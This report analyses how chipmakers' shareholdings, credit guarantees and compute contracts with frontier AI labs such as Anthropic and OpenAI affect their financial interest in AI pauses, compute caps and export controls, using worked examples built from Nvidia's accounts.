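# Chipmakers' financial stakes in AI labs and the politics of slowing AI

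## How chipmakers came to finance AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best known. These labs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and since about 2024 their chip suppliers have increasingly also become their shareholders, lenders and guarantors. Nvidia, the largest supplier, spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). In November 2026 seven technology suppliers together bought $26 billion of shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

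These deals matter for AI policy because many proposals for slowing AI down would limit how much computing a lab may use or who may buy chips. A company that sells chips has an obvious reason to dislike such limits, and owning part of a customer might give it another. A lab that depends on its suppliers' money might also find it harder to slow down voluntarily.

### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

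A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters. During training, computers run through huge amounts of text in small pieces (tokens), predict each next piece, and nudge the parameters to make the prediction a little better. Engineers call the computing power this takes compute, and count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

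training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical but realistic model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need around 9,500 years to do this, and 100,000 such chips working in parallel without problems would need 35 days. Developers also need computing power for failed experiments and for running the finished model for customers, which continues as long as people use it.

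The industry often measures this capacity by the electricity it draws. In a May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Who sells them

In this report, a chipmaker is a company that designs AI chips for others to use. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom mainly sell their chips. Nvidia is by far the biggest, with reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. AMD makes rival general-purpose AI chips, while Broadcom develops custom chips with large customers, including Google.

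Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they mainly rent them out through their cloud businesses and use many of them in-house. Both own large stakes in Anthropic. Google is unusual among these companies because it also owns Google DeepMind outright, so it holds shares in a direct competitor of its own lab. Microsoft also belongs with the cloud companies, although it relies more on other companies' chips. TSMC and Micron come up in the Anthropic deal too, but neither is a chipmaker in this sense. TSMC manufactures chips that others design, and Micron makes memory.

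Grouping Nvidia and the cloud companies together as "the chip industry" would hide differences in how they make money and in their stakes in Anthropic. Nvidia earns most of its money when hardware ships, so it depends on new orders. A cloud company collects rent over years and can shift idle machines to other customers or to its own products. The cloud companies also hold the large percentage stakes in Anthropic.

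### Pauses, pacing, thresholds and export controls

A pause halts the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Labs could keep running the models they already have. Pacing is a milder approach in which developers deliberately slow the improvement of frontier capabilities without stopping it.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties, or a ban, apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the imaginary training run above would use twelve times that amount. A threshold that triggers only reporting duties may not slow developers much, but one that triggers a ban limits how much compute they can use to train a model.

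An export control is a government limit on selling chips, or remote access to them, to certain countries or buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike the other measures, export controls do not restrict what domestic labs can train. They can reduce a chipmaker's sales while giving a lab it partly owns an advantage over Chinese rivals.

### From selling chips to financing the buyers

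Suppliers have financed their own customers before. During the dot-com boom, telecom equipment makers such as Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent money to the companies buying their equipment (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*). By the time the bubble burst, the five largest equipment makers had extended financing worth more than 123% of their combined earnings, and many of the borrowers failed.

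According to Kahn, Nvidia invested about $1 billion in AI startups in 2024, the year it also joined a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. It committed $30 billion to the company in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026).

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that Nvidia puts money into other companies when it thinks this is necessary to get new computing capacity built with its own hardware. NewStreet Research estimated, according to Kahn, that every $10 billion Nvidia puts into OpenAI would bring back $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. Nvidia's backing also makes borrowing cheaper. Startups building data centres had paid interest of up to 15%, while large established companies paid 6% to 9%. With Nvidia behind them, OpenAI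 and the data-centre company CoreWeave could borrow at rates closer to those of established companies.

Anthropic is an example of what a chip supplier risks by not investing in an AI lab. Google and Amazon invested billions in it early, but Nvidia did not. Anthropic built its software to run well on several kinds of chip and came to favour Google's and Amazon's. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, later said that not investing had been his mistake, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：英伟达豪掷百亿美元，Anthropic万亿IPO与芯片巨头深度绑定* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. Anthropic turned to Nvidia and Microsoft in November 2025, when its existing partners could not supply enough capacity. This is only one case, and price or availability may have influenced Anthropic's choice of chips as much as who owned its shares.

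Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money returns to it as revenue. The Next Web called the criticism partly unfair, because Nvidia usually takes minority positions in companies that have plenty of other customers. Kahn also judged in September 2025, before most of the spending, that the share of Nvidia's revenue that depended on such financing looked relatively small.

### The kinds of financial tie

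The simplest way for a chipmaker to have a financial stake in an AI lab is to own shares in it. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI gives it a stake that loses value if OpenAI's prospects worsen. Shares often carry votes, but those held by Anthropic's suppliers do not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

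A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The holder can profit if the market price rises above that price, and can otherwise let the warrant lapse. Nvidia has a warrant to buy up to $2.1 billion of stock in IREN, a data-centre operator converting from Bitcoin mining to AI, The Next Web reported. Suppliers can also grant warrants to their customers. AMD has granted OpenAI warrants to buy AMD shares, which OpenAI earns by buying and deploying AMD chips.

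In a credit guarantee, a supplier promises to pay a customer's lease or debt if the customer cannot. The largest example is in Pike County, Ohio, where an affiliate of OpenAI is to lease data centres with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly filing for July that it had agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion, covering defined parts of the lease and power payments. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to finish in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. The guarantees shrink over the 20-year leases and end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia's guarantees for all customers totalled $118 billion by November.

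Under a take-or-pay commitment, the customer must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its AI supercomputers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from SpaceX's share-offering documents. The fee is flat, so on its face it does not drop when the machines are idle, though a right to cancel would weaken the commitment. Anthropic also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put Anthropic's total contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. How much of this Anthropic would owe if it stopped using the capacity depends on each contract's terms.

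Suppliers can promise to buy as well. Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion deal to take any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others.

Some chipmakers lend to the AI labs they supply. Anthropic rents equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly fees with promissory notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion in total, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter. Broadcom has also owned shares in Anthropic since November.

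### Who owns what in December 2026

Announced sums and paid sums are easy to confuse in this field, so it helps to check them against filings.

The purchase of Anthropic shares is the clearest example of chipmakers financing an AI lab. When Anthropic named the seven buyers, the sale still depended on its public share offering, but both have since closed. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 313 million Class N shares at $83 each, for about $26.0 billion, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, puts Google's purchase at about $10 billion, AMD's at $2.5 billion and Broadcom's at about $1 billion. That leaves about $12.5 billion for the other four, which is consistent with the roughly $10 billion that Nvidia had planned to invest.

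Some of the $26 billion had been promised earlier. Google's purchase used half of the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it. AMD had already agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and its $2.5 billion counts toward that amount.

Nvidia probably paid for its $30 billion investment in OpenAI in instalments, some of which may still be outstanding, but its filings do not list OpenAI separately. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter of the deal, which ended on 26 April, records only $18.6 billion of cash spent on all securities without a public market. OpenAI is a private company, so Nvidia cannot have paid the full sum in cash that quarter. Over the six months to 26 July, Nvidia's net additions to its private shareholdings came to $31.0 billion, a figure that includes every other startup it backed. It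 also still owed $25 billion on promised investments in AI model makers and other private companies, with $18 billion of that due by the end of January 2027.

In November 2025, Nvidia made an earlier pledge of up to $10 billion to Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that "a portion" of this pledge, and of Microsoft's pledge of up to $5 billion, went into Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, but the size of that portion is unclear.

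The table's entries for xAI and for Microsoft's and Amazon's stakes in OpenAI rest on the companies' announcements, and are the least certain.

| Holder | Lab | Stake | Date | What was paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | February 2026 | Not all at once; full payment unconfirmed (Nvidia) |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion pledged, then about $10 billion more | November 2025; November 2026 | Part of the pledge by February 2026 (AllMind); the later purchase closed (Anthropic) |
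| Nvidia | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Size not confirmed | January 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | November 2026 | Held from earlier investments (Zinner) |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | November 2026 | Includes about $10 billion paid at closing (Zinner) |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion pledged, plus a share of the $26 billion sale | November 2025; November 2026 | Part of the pledge by February 2026 (AllMind); the later purchase closed (Anthropic) |
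| AMD | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | November 2026 | $2.5 billion (Zinner) |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | About $1 billion | November 2026 | Paid in full (Zinner) |
| Micron, TSMC | Anthropic | Shares of the $26 billion sale | November 2026 | Closed (Anthropic) |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, before later dilution | October 2025 | Held from earlier investments |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion pledged | February 2026 | Unconfirmed |

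The percentages for Amazon and Google are slightly too high because they exclude extra shares that the banks running the offering took up. The gap between the two kinds of chipmaker is still wide. Anthropic's offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that price, seven suppliers together bought less than 2% of the company for $26 billion, while Amazon alone holds more than 14%.

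### The argument to be tested

A chipmaker's sales interest in a policy is what it gains or loses through chip sales, and its equity interest is what it gains or loses through its shares in AI labs. Nvidia would have a sales interest in fast AI development even if it had never bought shares in a lab, so hostility to a pause is not by itself evidence that the shareholdings matter.

The worry about these deals can be stated as five premises and a conclusion. Premises 1 to 4 make a single argument, which fails if any one of them is false. Premise 5 is independent of the others and could be true even if no chipmaker ever lobbied anyone.

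1. A slowdown costs chipmakers money. Smaller or fewer training runs mean fewer chips sold, unless demand for running existing models fills the gap.
2. Lab stakes add materially to that cost. The equity interest has to be big enough, next to the sales interest, to change what a chipmaker wants or how badly it wants it.
3. Chipmakers act politically on it. They become a constituency, meaning a group with a shared material interest in a policy that acts politically to protect it.
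4. Their action changes policy. Governments adopt weaker rules than they otherwise would have, or none.
5. Supplier money keeps labs from holding back. A lab that wants to delay, shrink or cancel training or a release for safety reasons finds that its contracts and its need for funds make this too expensive.
6. So compute-based safety rules are weakened. Legislators water them down, labs have less room to go beyond them, and the rules may also depend on chipmakers as gatekeepers, private parties whose cooperation a rule needs in order to detect or prevent breaches by others.

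## What a slowdown would cost a chipmaker

Premises 1 and 2 are that a slowdown would cost chipmakers money and that their shares in AI labs would add a good deal to that cost. Nvidia's accounts are detailed enough for a rough check of both.

A chipmaker that has invested in its customers can lose through its sales, its shares and its guarantees:

loss = (profit margin × lost sales) + (ownership share × fall in lab value) + (guaranteed debt × rise in default probability)

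These are the sales term, the equity term and the credit term. The credit term is an average. If the chance of default on a $100 guarantee rises from 1% to 6%, the guarantor's average loss rises by $5, assuming it recovers nothing after a default.

### Nvidia's exposure

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of which came from data centres. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. It is a suitable measure of what a short slowdown would cost, because Nvidia would keep most of its engineers and its operating expenses ($9.2 billion that quarter) would hardly change. Rising memory prices are reducing the margin slightly. Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the results filing.

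Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, put Nvidia's announced investments in frontier labs at nearly $50 billion in August. That figure includes money Nvidia has promised but not yet paid, and is based on the price Nvidia agreed to pay for the shares. Nvidia has more to lose if the labs have become more valuable since then.

Nvidia's whole portfolio, which also includes companies such as CoreWeave, is about twice as large. Its July filing listed equity investments of $99 billion (Nvidia, 2026). Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in nine months, nearly as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own.

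### A worked example

Suppose that a slowdown has these effects:

- All customers together buy 20% less data-centre hardware than in the October quarter, for two quarters, and Nvidia never makes up the lost sales.
- Lab stakes that cost $50 billion lose 30% of their value.
- The probability of default on all $118 billion of guaranteed debt rises by five percentage points, and Nvidia recovers nothing.

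These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Nobody has observed how a real pause would affect any of them.

Sales term: 74.8% × 20% × $107.6 billion × 2 quarters = $32.2 billion

Equity term: 30% × $50 billion = $15.0 billion

Credit term: 5% × $118 billion = $5.9 billion

Lost sales make up about 61% of the $53.1 billion total. The lab shares would increase Nvidia's loss by nearly half compared with lost sales alone.

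A 20% cut would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue to about $86 billion a quarter, slightly less than the $89 billion it earned in the quarter to July. The cut would set that revenue back a little more than three months.

The credit term is almost certainly too high. The Ohio guarantees, $105 billion of the total, will not start to take effect before 2028, so a short slowdown in 2027 could trigger them only by doing lasting damage to OpenAI's finances. Even then, Nvidia could take over the lease, ask the landlord to find another tenant or start a sale, according to its filing. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse some losses, although it might not be able to if it went bankrupt. Without the Ohio guarantees, the remaining guarantees of about $13 billion would add only $0.65 billion to the expected loss.

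If OpenAI abandoned the Ohio site, losing the chip orders could hurt Nvidia more than paying the rent it guaranteed. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* estimates that each generation of hardware installed there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At the October margin, that is at least $112 billion of gross profit, more than the maximum Nvidia could owe under the guarantee. The company hopes the site will use several generations of hardware over 20 years.

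### When the equity term catches up

The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Sales term | Equity term | Credit term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 53.1 |
| The cut lasts four quarters | 64.4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 85.3 |
| Only labs cut their purchases by 20% | 8.7 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 29.6 |
| Labs buy nothing for two quarters, others buy as before | 43.3 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 64.2 |
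| Nvidia's whole $99 billion portfolio falls 30% | 32.2 | 29.7 | 5.9 | 67.8 |

With the example's other numbers unchanged, the equity term equals the sales term if the lab stakes fall 64%, if Nvidia holds about $107 billion of them, or if customers cut their purchases by only 9.3%.

The result depends most on which customers buy less. Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in August that AI labs would account for about a quarter of its business the following year. The two labs-only rows apply that proportion to the October quarter. If only the labs buy 20% less, Nvidia loses more on the shares it holds than on chip sales.

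The figure of a quarter is uncertain, though, because labs also rent Nvidia chips through cloud companies, and it is not clear how much of that Kress included. The July filing mentions one AI research company that contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue this way.

Labs would also keep buying chips to run the models they already have. Huang said in August that an AI agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a human user, and attributed much of the growth in demand to agents. If he is right, a halt to training might reduce labs' chip purchases by much less than training's current share of their computing. A long halt would reduce them more, since some of the expected growth in use presumably depends on better models.

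Gains on shares have at times been a large part of Nvidia's profit. In the six months to July they came to $23.7 billion, about a sixth of pre-tax profit. In the October quarter they shrank to $1.8 billion, Osmonbekov reported, after a $1 billion loss on stakes in private companies. Nvidia also publishes adjusted profit figures, which exclude these gains and losses. It carries private stakes at cost until a transaction or an impairment establishes a new value, so a fall in a private lab's value could take months to appear in Nvidia's accounts, while lost chip sales would appear in the next quarterly report.

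### Nvidia's own share price

Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on 18 November 2026. A 1% fall costs its shareholders $37 billion, which is more than the example's sales term and about two and a half times its equity term. The full $53.1 billion is 1.4% of the company's value. (Market value already reflects expected sales and investments, so it would be double counting to add it to the formula.)

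Investors care far more about Nvidia's growth than about two weak quarters. In August the company forecast that revenue would grow 70% in its next fiscal year, to between $690 billion and $700 billion. Analysts had expected about $570 billion. The shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading, Gerut reported. At Nvidia's market value then, that rise was worth about $200 billion, or 13 times the equity term.

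If a slowdown only returned growth to what analysts had expected before that forecast, Nvidia would lose about $120 billion of revenue in a year and, at a 72% margin, about $86 billion of gross profit. That is nearly six times the equity term, and Nvidia would still grow by more than 40% that year.

This makes it hard to argue that the lab shares are Nvidia's main reason to oppose a lasting slowdown. Nvidia's July filing also supports this. In it, the company warns that AI rules could raise costs, "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our products", and leave it with fewer customers, but it does not mention the value of its investments in that passage. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence about what worries Nvidia's managers most.

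### Why the losses arrive together

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed". If AI spending falters, Nvidia sells fewer chips and the companies it has invested in lose value.

Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic protect it against competition between the two labs. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, Nvidia can lose on one stake and gain on the other while selling roughly as many chips as before. But a pause that binds every lab would reduce the value of both stakes and chip orders at the same time, so the shareholdings make Nvidia more vulnerable to an industry-wide slowdown.

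Some of Nvidia's other contracts have the same weakness. Its promises to pay for smaller cloud companies' unsold capacity stood at $32 billion in the October quarter. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the companies' rental revenue if business goes well. "We get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. In a slump, Nvidia would sell less hardware and have to pay for idle machines, a loss that the three-term formula leaves out.

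Nor could Nvidia quickly sell its way out. In late July, restrictions on resale covered $36.9 billion of its shares in listed companies.

Critics of circular financing worry that reported demand may overstate what customers would buy on their own. Nvidia's revenue over the nine months to October was about $294 billion. By a crude calculation, if every dollar it spent on shares had come back as chip orders, its own money would have funded a fifth of its sales. The true share could be lower, since some of the money went to companies such as the glassmaker Corning, which supplies optical fibre for data centres. It could also be higher, because a startup with Nvidia's backing can borrow more from others and spend that on chips too.

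In July newspapers reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the Ohio project. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, whom Gerut quotes, put the loss of market value at $250 billion, the same amount as the possible guarantee. The annual price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years roughly doubled, from 0.40% to 0.82% of the insured amount.

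Expected defaults cannot account for a fall that large. Even a ten-percentage-point rise in the probability of default on $250 billion would add only $25 billion to expected losses. Some investors may have concluded that OpenAI could not afford its orders without help, which would be a bad sign for future sales. The reports also mentioned a possible deal to finance $350 billion of chip purchases, so the guarantee may not explain the whole reaction.

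Kress rejected the criticism in August, telling investors that the labs had real customers and fast-growing use, and that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. The Next Web judged in the spring that most of Nvidia's investments were small enough that writing them down would not impair its core business. The worked example supports that view, since the $15 billion loss on lab shares is less than a fifth of Nvidia's $77.5 billion operating profit in the October quarter.

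### Would Nvidia really lose the sales?

Customers might only postpone the orders that the example counts as permanently lost. At a discount rate of 10% a year, making the same $32.2 billion of gross profit six months late would cost Nvidia about $1.6 billion.

The lab shares seem to be the main loss here because the comparison unfairly pairs a six-month slowdown with a 30% fall in the labs' value. Investors who expect a six-month slowdown have little reason to mark the labs down that much. A large fall makes sense mainly if they expect a long pause or fear that this one will be the first of many, and in either case Nvidia would lose sales permanently too.

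Delay has become more expensive for Nvidia because it has committed to buy so much from its suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the supply orders, but it warns in its filing that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand disappoints. In the example, the parts for the missing products would cost about $10.8 billion. If Nvidia had to buy them anyway and could never use them, the sales term would rise from $32.2 billion to the full $43 billion of lost revenue.

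Nvidia has already taken a smaller loss of the kind a slowdown could cause. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase obligations after the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Most of the chips that labs use would be much easier to sell to someone else, because they weren't made for a single market.

Unmet demand is the better reason to doubt the sales term. Huang said in August that demand was growing by about 100% a year, but that Nvidia had enough supply to grow sales by only 70%. If this year's sales are 100, customers would want 200 next year and Nvidia could supply 170, leaving 30 unmet. Labs would buy about a quarter of the 170, or 42.5, so a 20% cut in their purchases would free up 8.5. Customers still waiting could absorb all of that, since the unmet demand would be more than three times as large. Kress similarly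 called Nvidia's platform "fungible", meaning that another customer can use it if a partner changes its plans.

Executives made these claims to investors before the autumn fall in AI shares. Some of the unmet demand also comes from labs, and a rule that restricted their training would reduce it. But even if labs accounted for half of it, 15 would remain, which is still more than 8.5.

Prices might fall before sales volumes did. According to Birmingham, Nvidia has been raising prices by about 15% to cover more expensive memory, which is easier when customers are queuing. If a shorter queue forced it to charge 5% less for data-centre products over two quarters, it would lose about $10.8 billion in revenue, and its profit would fall by the same amount because the products would cost just as much to make.

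Nvidia's shares in AI labs therefore matter more when chips are scarce. While other buyers are waiting, a modest limit on training reduces Nvidia's sales only slightly, and the fall in the value of its stakes could be most of its immediate loss. Once no buyers are waiting, lost sales again make up most of the loss.

### Amazon and Google

The calculation is very different for the cloud companies. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic was worth about $219 billion at the public offering price. A 30% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the stake's value by $66 billion. Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment to Amazon's cloud averages roughly $5 billion every six months. If Anthropic cut that by 20% for two quarters, Amazon would lose about $1 billion in revenue and a smaller amount of profit. Actual spending will probably be uneven, but even if Anthropic spent five times the average,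 the fall in the stake's value would still be at least 13 times the lost revenue. If the contract is take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, Amazon might lose almost no sales.

A general slowdown would also reduce what other AI companies pay Amazon. To match the fall in the value of its Anthropic stake, Amazon would have to lose $66 billion of cloud revenue in six months while its costs stayed the same.

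Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic was worth about $201 billion at the offering price, so the same fall would cost it $60 billion. A pause binding every lab could also reduce the value of Google's own lab, Google DeepMind. If Anthropic alone slowed down, Google would lose money on its Anthropic shares but might win customers for its own models.

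## Which safety policies a lab stake turns a chipmaker against

Owning part of a lab gives a chipmaker reasons to oppose some safety policies and support others. Comparing two imaginary companies helps separate these reasons from the ones it already had as a chip seller. The first sells AI chips but owns no lab shares, so it wants to sell as many chips as possible, whether buyers use them for training models, running models or safety research. The second owns shares in several labs but sells no chips, so it would be glad if its labs bought fewer, as long as their revenue held up.

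Investors like this already exist. Venture capital firms used to avoid backing rival startups, but a 2026 Los Angeles Times article on Magzter reported that OpenAI shareholders Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital were expected to join a funding round for Anthropic.

The table shows what each imaginary company would want if it cared only about money. A real chipmaker with lab shares has both interests.

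| Policy | Chip seller with no lab shares | Lab investor with no chip sales | Effect of a lab stake on a chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Against, unless other buyers are waiting for chips | Against a long pause; possibly for a short one that binds every rival | More hostile to a long pause |
| Cap on training compute | Weakly against | Against, if its labs are in the lead | More hostile |
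| Reporting threshold | Almost indifferent | Weakly for, at most | Little change |
| Export control | Against | For | Less hostile |
| On-chip verification | Against, unless it opens closed markets | Depends on the rule it would enforce | Unclear |

### How much chip demand a pause removes

A pause frees the chips that labs use for research and training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and training in 2024 and about half in 2025. The proportion may be rising at Anthropic. Its share-offering documents imply that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, although the rest includes free users and internal use as well as research.

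Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used 45% of it and devoted 55% of that to research and training, a pause covering all this work would free about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

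Chip orders could fall by more than a quarter, because new chips add to the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it stands at 100 units and would triple again, orders would be 200. If the five labs stopped all research and training and used the freed machines to serve customers, everyone's other uses would grow from 75 units to 225. With 100 units already installed, orders would be only 125, a fall of 37.5%. A year later, if growth continued at the same pace, the shortfall would be 25%.

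A pause on final training runs alone would have a much smaller effect. Epoch AI found that these runs used a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments. The last row below assumes that final runs use a fifth of the labs' research compute, or 5% of the world's stock.

The right-hand column uses Huang's August claim that customers wanted 200 units for every 170 Nvidia could supply. If he was right, orders could fall by 15% before Nvidia sold any fewer chips.

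| What the labs stop | Fall in orders, first year | Fall in sales if buyers are queuing |
|---|---|---|
| All research and training | 37.5% | 26% |
| Any growth in research and training | 25% | 12% |
| Final training runs only | 7.5% | None |

So the buyers waiting for chips could make up for a modest cut in labs' purchases, but not for a complete halt to their research. The example leaves out some things that would reduce the loss. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance, so a pause of a few months might change few of its orders. There is also evidence besides Huang's word that other uses are short of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

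However, a long pause would probably slow the growth in use assumed in the example. A pause would also matter more to chipmakers in future if frontier labs keep growing faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and grew their compute a third faster than everyone else, their share would double in two and a half years.

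### Slowing down without idling chips

Several proposals would slow dangerous research while keeping chips in use. IFP, an American think tank, suggested in August 2026 that pacing should mean moving computing power and staff from the riskiest automated AI research to running existing models, building applications or making further research safer. IFP argued that this need not slow innovation overall. A chipmaker with no lab shares would have little reason to object, and might welcome the shift if applications needed more chips than research did.

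Gan's paper models such a choice with an imaginary lab that starts with 50% of its compute in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator who wants more safety research must take the compute from either customers or capability research. In the model, a stronger AI does research faster, and the lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator decides.

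At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Halving the share of compute used for capability research moves a quarter of the lab's compute to other work, and its suppliers lose nothing. This adds only 4.1 months, because research speed depends on the square root of the compute and the lab keeps getting more chips.

But the suppliers lose nothing in the model because Gan assumes a fixed stock of chips and does not model how a rule would change orders. Gan notes that a lab unable to use its freed compute would eventually build less, but expects this to happen after the period studied. The model therefore shows that research can slow while chips stay fully used, but it does not show how many new chips labs would order.

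It is also uncertain whether freed machines would suit other work. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", Gan reports, but also warns that the company could end up with infrastructure that does not fit its needs. Unsuitable machines would be better for a chip seller at first, because idle chips cannot replace new orders. In the example above, orders would fall by 25% instead of 37.5%, but the lab's shareholders would have to pay for the idle machines.

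### What a pause does to the labs' value

Training is expensive enough that a pause binding every rival could improve a lab's finances for a while. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training-related compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion, but without the training spending the loss would have been $1.1 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, both Anthropic and OpenAI now report their profitability with and without training costs.

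A lab could not save this money by stopping alone, because customers would leave for better models. A joint pause removes that danger among the labs it covers, but not from developers outside it. Epoch AI estimated in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If open-weight developers kept training, they could catch up during a six-month pause, and customers would have less reason to pay Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices.

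Even a pause that no lab could evade would reduce the value of a chipmaker's stake if it lasted long enough. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation were presumably paying for income from models it has not trained yet. A few months of savings on training would not make up for losing several years of that income.

### Racing and common ownership

Economists have studied for decades a related problem, in which an investor who owns shares in several competitors may prefer them to compete less. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, explain it with two firms of equal size. If one cuts its prices, it wins customers from the other, but the firms' combined profit falls because prices are lower. The price cut may benefit someone who owns only the first firm, but someone who owns equal stakes in both loses money.

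AI labs compete through training as well as prices. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each spend an extra $10 billion on training to take customers from each other, but each ends up with the customers it had before. An investor who owns 10% of each lab loses $2 billion. A chipmaker that receives half of the $20 billion, at Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8%, gains about $7.5 billion. If the chipmaker also owns 10% of each lab, it still gains about $5.5 billion overall.

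For a chipmaker to prefer a truce in a race like this, its stake in the labs has to be larger than

break-even stake = share of the spending that reaches the chipmaker × its profit margin

With these numbers, the break-even stake is 37%. In November, Nvidia bought 0.7% of Anthropic for about $10 billion. Nvidia therefore gains from a race between labs it partly owns, and its shares in them reduce that gain only slightly.

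A cloud company could be in a different position. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. If it received a third of Anthropic's extra spending and kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, its break-even stake would be 10%, so it could gain from a truce, at least on the Anthropic side.

All this assumes that the race only moves customers between labs. Better models also attract new customers, so shareholders may want the spending as much as suppliers do. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is hard to explain by business taken from rivals alone. The larger the share of spending that brings in new customers, the weaker the common-ownership argument for a slowdown.

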